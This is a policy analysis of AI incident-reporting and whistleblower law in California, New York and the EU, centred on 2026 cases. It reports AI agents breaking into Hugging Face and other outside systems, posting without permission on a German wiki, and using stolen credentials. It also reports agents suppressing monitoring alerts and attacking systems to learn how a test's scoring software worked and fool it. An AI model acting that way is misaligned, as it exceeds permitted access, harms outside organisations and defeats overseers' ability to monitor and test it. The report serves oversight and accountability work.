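*Catastrophic harm.* The law's list of dangerous conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the agents did both. However, the damage was far below the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The attack may well have shown that something much worse could happen, but this part of the definition applies only once a risk has materialised.

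*Loss of control.* In ordinary language, this is exactly what happened. Again, the law requires death or bodily injury.

*Deception.* The state's conclusion is most open to argument here, because this category does not require anyone to be hurt. The agents bypassed the controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet, but a model can get through a hole in a network without deceiving anyone. The agents also used stolen credentials, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Using stolen credentials is deceptive, but the agents used them to get into Hugging Face's servers, and the law requires deception "against the frontier developer".

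OpenAI could also offer the weak defence that the models were in an evaluation at the time, but the law exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and this one tested hacking skills. Hundreds of agents attacking a company without their developer noticing also seems like decent evidence of increased catastrophic risk. The missing element is therefore most likely proof that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, and OpenAI holds most of the records that could show this.

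A later disclosure fits the deception category better. Boone reports that in early October OpenAI said it had found that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Hiding an alert from an overseer comes close to the ordinary meaning of deception. If an agent did this outside a test, and in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had to tell Cal OES, but the public has no right to see whether OpenAI made that report.

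California learned more about OpenAI's tests by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

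Under SB 53, OpenAI had to report these losses of control only if they injured someone, caused catastrophic harm or met the deception test. It could have lost control of its agents 80 times and complied without reporting any of those incidents. The figure also depends on OpenAI's own count, and the state alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

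### Deadlines and what a report contains

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or another public safety agency. Cal OES might therefore not be the first to hear about the most urgent cases.

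As in the EU, the start date is open to argument. A developer could say that it discovered a *critical safety incident* only once it had established that the model was deceiving it.

SB 53 requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A complete report could fit on half a page, and a developer that learns more can choose whether to amend it. An expert with only a Californian report might therefore know that a model had deceived its developer without knowing how it did so. The EU's Code of Practice calls for far more information.

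Members of the public can use the same mechanism, so a company whose servers an AI agent has attacked could report the incident. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. Anyone filling in the form is also asked to explain why the incident qualifies. A victim can usually describe the intrusion but may not know which model was responsible, how much computing power was used to train it, or whether it had deceived its developer.

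Even if no incident has occurred, large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also explain in their safety frameworks how they manage these risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

These summaries could be more valuable to a panel than incident reports, because they may cover a dangerous model months before release and before anything goes wrong. But as evidence they resemble an unpublished system card, because the developer does the assessment and holds the full version.

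### Who may see the reports

No expert panel receives any of these reports. SB 53 allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity or national security. The list omits outside experts, other states and foreign governments. The law does not include summaries of internal risk among the documents these offices may share, and within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may read them.

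Incident reports and risk summaries are also exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot use that law to get copies. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a sensible reason to withhold a report describing a weakness that other models still have, but a much poorer reason to exclude experts who have signed a confidentiality declaration, as the EU panel's members have.

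The exemption limits what people can demand from the state, but SB 53 does not stop a developer from sharing its own report. The AI Office could therefore send each developer a request for information seeking copies of everything it has filed in California. The EU panel could then compare what a company told the two authorities about the same event.

California could receive fewer reports without any drop in incidents. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as SB 53's, and a developer may then comply by following that document instead. That document does not have to require reports to California.

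### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump’s opposition* reports that the duties start in January 2027 and that developers will have to audit their protections every year.

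| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four kinds of critical safety incident involving a frontier model | A safety incident at a developer with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
| Recipient | Cal OES, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | The state, with oversight by a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
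| Audit | No required audit, though large developers must describe how they use outside assessors | Yearly audit of protections against misuse such as building bioweapons |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois also has a framework inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. But US states disagree on key definitions and on scope, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares several state bills with international rules up to June 2026. One added condition, such as SB 53's requirement of bodily injury, can exclude most incidents. Whether an event is reportable in Illinois therefore depends on that state's own definition of an incident, and California's answer may not apply.

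From 2027, New York could learn of an incident 12 days before California does. A panel that obtained both reports could look for differences between them, since a company may describe an event more candidly in the first few days than after two weeks of legal review. But matching reports would not confirm each other, because the same developer would have written both.

### Attempts to change SB 53

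OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face intrusion, it called for the California law to "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted by Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It proposed requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*. It also proposed stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI said that, without substantial federal legislation, it supported "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that could later become a national standard.

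Required monitoring would address a real failure, since according to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face told it. But monitoring alone would not lower the reporting threshold. A developer that watched its models more closely would find more escapes, and it usually would not have to report them if nobody was hurt. California would have to amend its definition of a critical safety incident to require reports of these escapes.

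Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, would have preferred his original bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including incidents in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested. The Hugging Face intrusion would have had a good chance of meeting that test. A fair objection is that developers would disagree about how much an incident had increased the risk, and SB 53's deception category already has this problem.

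OpenAI's own practice suggests a clearer test. By the end of September it had notified 100 outside organisations, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. It sent these notices when, for example, a model had bypassed a third party's security controls or might have impaired an online service. The company could apply the same standard when deciding what to report to the state.

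OpenAI made its request little more than a week before the Legislature's 31 August deadline for passing bills. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight", which suggests that at least part of the work was still to come. A new Legislature convenes on 7 December and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so any further change to the statute will probably need the next governor's signature.

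SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This list does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, so the annual review will not necessarily fix the reporting threshold.

### Checking a developer against its own promises

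Outsiders can check compliance with another part of SB 53 without seeing any confidential report. A large developer must publish its safety framework and comply with it, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Anyone can compare the framework with what the company does and send the findings to the Attorney General. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made a complaint of this kind in September 2026 that compared OpenAI's conduct with its published promises.

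The state's November lawsuit makes a similar comparison with better access to evidence. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies. The cover of the complaint cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It said that since the intrusion it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta's allegations remain unproven, and in the reply Boone reports, OpenAI does not directly address whether it kept its earlier promises.

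This kind of check works best when a promise is specific. If a developer commits to publishing an evaluation before each release, an outsider can check whether it did. A commitment to "robust monitoring" is much harder to test because the evidence is inside the company. Developers write their own frameworks, so the law gives them some reason to be vague.

California says it has struggled to get evidence from OpenAI even with a subpoena. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI responded with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing its investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. If the state is right, a watchdog group with no legal powers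 has little chance of seeing the records the state sought.

### What Cal OES could do with the reports, and what a panel could learn

Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53's approach "trust but verify," in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check that evidence. The Carnegie report describes triage, or how officials sort incident information and decide what needs attention, as an early choice that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. It also says the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Cal OES may take the advice seriously, since one of the report's writers, Michael Chen, now works there. Another writer now works at Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group is at OpenAI.

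The most informative AI incident may be one that is already over and hurt nobody. An emergency office would naturally start with reports in which people are in danger, which makes sense for fires and floods. But a case in which a model deceived its overseers for a week should get a technical review even if the developer has since shut the model down. Cal OES may need outside specialists for such reviews, and SB 53 does not set up a panel to provide them.

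Reports are also hard to verify, because SB 53 gives Cal OES no specific power to demand the records behind them. The office can compare a report with public accounts and reports from victims. If these conflict, the obvious next step is to involve the Attorney General, who can issue subpoenas.

Outside experts will have to rely mostly on a yearly summary. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

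Suppose the first summary records two incidents, both involving deception and one during internal use. A panel would learn that at least one developer believed its model had deceived it in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. That would be a good reason to question every leading developer. But the panel would not know whether both incidents came from the same company, which models were involved, what the models did or whether anyone had fixed the problem. Few companies train models this large, so almost any extra detail could identify the developer, and Cal OES may leave out the details that experts most need.

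A summary recording no incidents would be harder to interpret. There might have been none, or developers might have failed to notice them, judged them below the threshold or broken the law by not reporting them. A victim might also have sent a report that Cal OES chose not to review. Such a summary should therefore never count as evidence that models are behaving safely.

Cal OES could make the summary more useful without identifying anyone. It could publish how many reports it received as well as how many it reviewed, how many came from the public, and how long developers took to file theirs. It could also publish how many incidents it judged to be below the threshold, a count that would include the Hugging Face intrusion.

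## Who discovered and who reported the AI incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had entered or misused other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests. The EU's duty to report serious incidents was in force throughout, but only one of these incidents definitely led to a formal report to the AI Office. In the three cases with the fullest public record, outsiders spotted OpenAI's models before OpenAI said anything publicly.

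### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, took credentials and copied some private data. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This is the company's own account, but it includes warning signs the company missed.

| Date | What happened | Time from the break-in |
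|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | About 6 weeks before |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens an internal security incident after agents cause an outage, then resumes testing within days | 6 days before |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, having already gone to law enforcement | 5 days after |
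| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity | 8 days after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 9 days after |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its models as the intruder | 10 days after |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports | 46 days after |

The longest delay came before the break-in. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July outage did not realise that agents had been communicating, so they did not use what the internal team had seen in May. Engineers fixed the faults they knew about and rebuilt the affected server, which also wiped the agents' messages. The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, saw only one transcript from before the wipe (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had destroyed evidence before it knew there was anything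 to investigate, and the EU's Code of Practice has no rule against that.

OpenAI also has software that monitors the written reasoning of many of its models, but it did not run this software on these evaluations. It later found that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had also contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face may still have been slower than it wanted to be, since the agents first ran commands on its servers on a Saturday and it has since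 improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week".

There are two accounts of how OpenAI found out. In its August account, its own alert led staff to the agents, staff linked the agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI then notified Hugging Face. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI claims it learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face told it. In both accounts Hugging Face knew first, and by 20 July its public notice had been up for four days. A panel could try to resolve the differences by asking both companies for their first messages to each other.

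OpenAI did report this incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and to Bastians and Herbosch. The date is less certain because it rests on one unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, which cites a Commission official as saying that both companies informed the Commission before they went public. If so, the AI Office had heard from OpenAI by 21 July, well within the Code's five-day deadline if the period began on 20 July. But that early warning may not have been the formal report.

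Whether OpenAI had to report at all is open to dispute. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from cep, makes this point, and the legal research institute LawAI makes it about US state laws.

### The German wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, as a message board. They left about 18,000 messages there, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that the agents had permission to read the site but not to write on it. The site's owner said the incident felt like an old-fashioned attack by internet trolls.

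The agents did not hide who they were. Some used names such as "OpenAIMar31Scout", according to Euractiv's *Quand les agents d'OpenAI prennent le contrôle de votre site web*. Anyone who read the posts could have guessed where they came from, but the wiki was dormant and few people were reading it.

TNW reports that outside researchers found the posts. Reuters broke the story on 4 September, about four months after the activity began, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day. Reuters also established that OpenAI's leadership knew about the incident weeks before the company said anything, so at least part of the delay was a decision not to tell the public.

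Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed a formal report about the wiki. On 7 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. TNW, citing Reuters, took this to be a report about the wiki. The Brussels Times covered Regnier's remarks without linking the report to a particular incident. On 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in but not the wiki.

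Regnier most likely meant the Hugging Face report, and some journalists probably connected his answer to the wiki because they had just asked about it. But he would not say when OpenAI had sent the report, and the date might have shown which incident it covered. Hennis used the wiki as an example of a company reporting more than the law clearly required, but that example would not hold if Euractiv is right. Several of these articles seem to depend on one spokesman's remark, so a panel should count them as one piece of evidence.

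### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public registry from which programmers download software written in Ruby. On 11 September, outside security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May. The researchers said the agents had, among other things, tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw.

OpenAI disputes part of this. Euractiv reports that the company said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit any flaw.

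Both sides agree that the agents used the registry but disagree about what the agents were trying to do there. OpenAI's reply could mean that staff searched complete records and found nothing, or that the records from May have gaps, so it isn't quite a denial. The researchers can study the traces the agents left outside OpenAI, but a failed attempt may leave very few. The best evidence would be the agents' commands and written reasoning from those days, and the AI Office could ask OpenAI for both.

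A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that by 18 September the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI but had no formal report. That statement, as reported, establishes only that no report had arrived, although Soares describes it as the Commission admitting that OpenAI had failed to submit a required one. A failed attempt to exploit a flaw would probably cause none of the harms listed in the Act, so OpenAI has a respectable argument that it did not have to report the incident. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, since the one incident it did report seems to be the most serious.

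### Anthropic, the UK testers, Google and Meta

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. By 9 September it had disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests, including one in which a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. The finding of recklessness is more credible than the finding of no concealment, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own models. An outsider would have to search the same records to confirm that the models hid nothing.

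UK government testers reported another case, which Anthropic does not count among its four. It is probably the one in the UK AI Security Institute's incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues link to that report when they mention that other companies' agents have also built improvised message boards.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had broken into another company during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies. The Brussels Times lists China's Alibaba among the companies that have faced similar incidents, but gives no details.

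### Comparing the cases

| Case | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | 16 July from the victim, 21 July from OpenAI | Yes, on an unconfirmed date |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | From May | 4 September, about four months later | Probably not, though accounts conflict |
| OpenAI and RubyGems | May | 11 September, about four months later | None by 18 September |
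| Anthropic's four incidents | Unclear | 30 July to 9 September | Unclear, though Anthropic reportedly told the Commission before going public |
| The UK testers' case | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Unclear | August | Unclear |
| Google | Unclear | 18 September | Unclear |

The next table applies the four questions about independence to the same cases.

| Case | Who noticed? | Who decided to tell? | Who wrote the account? | Who can check it? |
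|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The victim | The victim, then OpenAI | The victim, OpenAI and outside investigators | The victim, from its logs; the investigators in part; the AI Office, if it demands records |
| OpenAI and the German wiki | Outside researchers, though OpenAI's leaders knew weeks before it spoke | The researchers and Reuters | The researchers and Reuters | Outsiders, from the posts the agents left |
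| OpenAI and RubyGems | Outside researchers | The researchers | The researchers, with OpenAI disputing part of it | The registry's operators in part; the AI Office, if it obtains OpenAI's transcripts |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Apparently Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | The affected organisations in part; the AI Office, if it demands records |
| The UK testers' case | Government testers | Government testers | Government testers | The testers, from their own records |
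| Meta | Unclear | Unclear, though Meta confirmed it | Meta and the press | The affected company in part |
| Google | Apparently Google | Google | Google | The three affected companies in part |

Seven rows, three of them about one company, are too few to calculate useful percentages. They also don't show that OpenAI's models misbehave more often than other companies' models. OpenAI's agents happened to attack a company with its own security team, and the incident led researchers and journalists to look for more. A developer that attracts less scrutiny will have fewer recorded incidents.

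The table also leaves out every incident that nobody found or that someone found but didn't disclose. Outsiders discovered the three OpenAI cases because the agents had left traces on a company's servers, a public wiki and a public registry. If the agents had done the same things on a private server whose owner never read the logs, the table would have no row for them. OpenAI told California's Attorney General about more than 80 losses of control, so even the known incidents greatly outnumber the rows.

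Developers sometimes respond to outside findings by saying they already knew. On 25 September a group called Parse published a technical reconstruction of what the agents had done in the Hugging Face case. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI replied that the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it without seeing when the investigation began. It matters whether a developer has a monitoring problem or knew about the activity and chose to keep quiet. A panel may not be able to tell which, even from a formal report, because the Commission's template does not ask when the developer became aware.

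Hugging Face went public in the middle of July, and within about two months OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all admitted break-ins. The Hugging Face disclosure may have led the other developers to search their own logs, or made it less embarrassing to admit what they had already found. Alternatively, several companies' models may have become capable of break-ins at about the same time. A panel could ask each developer when it began its search and why. If the Hugging Face disclosure did prompt the others, publishing even one report could lead developers to disclose several more incidents.

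### What the AI Office asked

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 developers in August 2026. According to Soares, it asked how they protect their models against security threats, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. Constantin reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

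These questions are mainly about a developer's practices, so a company could probably have answered them honestly in August without mentioning that its agents had filled up a wiki in May.

The Commission took a harder line in September. On the day the researchers published their RubyGems findings, Regnier told journalists it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

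The later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with the break-ins themselves. By late November they included a question about how many incidents had happened, according to Uuk.

The AI Office thus took more than three months to move from asking about general practices to asking for a count of incidents. A count is much easier to check. OpenAI has already given California a figure, so the AI Office can compare OpenAI's answer with that figure and ask about any difference. Developers also have a reason to answer carefully because, as TNW points out, the Commission can fine them for incomplete information.

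The October and November requests that the press has described went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google and Meta had confirmed break-ins by then. The Commission may have contacted them less publicly, or their incidents may have been less serious. But if it questions only companies that have attracted attention, it will learn little about the others. The scientific panel has contributed to the requests, so it is in a good position to suggest sending the same questions to every leading developer.

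Uuk, whom Soares quotes, argues that requests alone are "not enough to enforce the AI Act." Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can respond to an incident by saying it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. Pandit thinks the more important question is which powers could prevent the next incident, and suggests that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer has resolved the safety problems.

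### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face case

In July 2026, almost everything known about the Hugging Face break-in came from OpenAI, the company responsible for it, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance complained in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Four days later, in an update to its original disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, would assess how the models had behaved.

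Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

*Scope.* The investigation covered seven agreed questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had requested one of the seven, on whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to 7–13 July. The investigators say that the agreed period began on 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts they reviewed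 dated from 7 July or later.

The agreement also excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. The public learned about the wiki nine days after the investigators published their report. A footnote in the report had already noted that, according to several OpenAI researchers, the models had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. A panel reading such a report should therefore pay attention to remarks on matters outside the report's scope and ask the developer about them.

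*Access.* The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They spoke at some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked. They also could not question the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers. If the model still exists in encrypted form, the AI Office could try to have it evaluated, although lawyers dispute whether the Office's powers cover unreleased models.

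OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts selected with keyword searches. After the investigators pointed out in a draft that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and shared 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. To test the larger set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. A panel could use the same method whenever a developer supplies two sets of records that should match.

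*Analysis.* Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators list several errors their AI agents made. They could not rule out that Sol had misled them, though they saw no specific sign of it. About 7% of the transcripts also contained commands that the attacking agents had faked in small experiments. A panel should therefore have more confidence in findings that the investigators checked by hand or against a second source than in their descriptions of individual episodes.

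*Control over the text.* OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 pieces of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public version. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

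METR depends on good relations with developers, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They also admit that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but it shows that a developer can influence a report without asking for changes.

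The investigation still produced a fuller account than OpenAI's alone. OpenAI names the agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a main cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked so they could fool it. OpenAI also describes this motive, so the accounts differ in emphasis but do not contradict each other. The investigators' account is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests, because it describes agents studying how people check on them. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or verify its claims, so a panel should not treat their work as confirmation of it.

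### OpenAI's framework for reporting misaligned behaviour

In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on an OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident on 5 September 2026, it promised a disclosure framework within weeks and said it was past time for the industry to agree on reporting standards. It announced the framework in a post on 16 September. According to Euractiv, the framework is internal and meant to speed up incident reporting, and OpenAI used the same post to disclose further cases of misalignment, or unintended model behaviour.

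The framework could help most with cases like the wiki, where nobody has demonstrated harm and it is doubtful that the law requires a report. Before the announcement, TNW had asked whether OpenAI would set a threshold for misaligned behaviour that causes no damage. A low threshold would give panels early evidence that the EU and Californian reporting duties mostly don't cover. But OpenAI can raise its own threshold later, and breaking an internal rule does not by itself lead to a fine.

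Faster reporting also depends on staff recognising an incident and telling the right people, which did not happen in May. In August, OpenAI announced changes to address this. If its monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also says it is setting clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run. The AI Office could ask for the log of these severe alerts and compare it with the incidents OpenAI reports.

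By the end of September, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations. These notices may be more useful to a panel than the framework, because each recipient can search its own logs and describe what it finds without OpenAI's help.

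## How employees and other insiders can report, and what protects them

Staff at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but the public learned of this only after the break-in. Any of those staff could have become a whistleblower, someone who reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through their work. A potential whistleblower has to work out whether the law covers them, what they may report and to whom, how much proof they need, and what will happen next. The answers determine whether the report is a protected disclosure, which means the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it.

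### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53 gives its special protection to "covered employees". According to the text in AGORA, these are employees of a frontier developer who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

Nobody yet knows how many people that includes. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out a broad and a narrow reading of the definition. The broad reading covers everyone who works on information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. The narrow one covers only the safety team, or even just the members who deal with catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but expects that a court may have to decide. Employees have to judge whether they are covered before they report, and could lose their jobs if they are wrong.

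The definition leaves out contractors, because California's Labor Code protects only employees. Developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (probing a model for weaknesses). LawAI notes that a contractor who works full time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee. Outside evaluators have no protection either. If the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had reported a concern to California's Attorney General, SB 53 would not have stopped OpenAI from ending their access.

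SB 53 does not mention former staff. If a developer fires a covered employee for reporting, the employee can sue because they reported while employed. Someone who reports after leaving is in a weaker position. Their best argument may be that the law forbids developers from even making a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting, so a gag clause signed during employment was never valid.

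Employees outside the definition can rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law for employees in every industry. SB 53 expressly preserves it, including for staff who report violations of SB 53 itself. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls section 1102.5 the most important existing protection for employees at frontier AI companies. Its main gap is that it protects reports of lawbreaking but not of dangers that break no law.

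### What an employee may report in California

A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee may make the second kind of report even if the developer has not broken any law.

But the danger must meet the same threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short, as would a risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. The law's list of dangerous conduct also applies, so a cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out doesn't count, however large the risk.

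Developers must report incidents only for frontier models, but the whistleblower provisions cover foundation models, a wider category with no minimum computing power. A covered employee could therefore warn about a smaller model made by the same developer, even if the developer would not have to report an incident involving it.

This might not have protected a covered employee who reported what OpenAI's agents were doing in May. The agents had arguably evaded OpenAI's control, but the employee would also have needed good reason to think that this could lead to harm on that scale. A cautious lawyer might have advised waiting for more evidence, which could have delayed the report until after the break-in in July.

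Reporting a violation can be easier, and the general law allows any employee to do it. LawAI's examples of violations include failing to report a critical safety incident, making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow a published safety framework. LawAI sees this as a major success of SB 53 because employees can now correct their company's public claims about safety, though only in reports to the government. For example, an employee could report that the company skipped a test it had promised in its safety framework.

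### Where a report can go

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025) complains in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the text does not specify whether it means the state or the US Attorney General. It most likely means California's, because the same law requires the Attorney General to send a yearly report to the state Legislature. Luskin and LawAI both question whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

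Cal OES, which receives developers' incident reports, is not on this list, but the general law protects reports of violations to any government agency. An employee could therefore tell Cal OES that the company had failed to report an incident. Employees can also call a whistleblower hotline run by the Attorney General, who refers calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation.

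SB 53 does not expressly protect an employee who goes to the press or the public, even if the danger is imminent.

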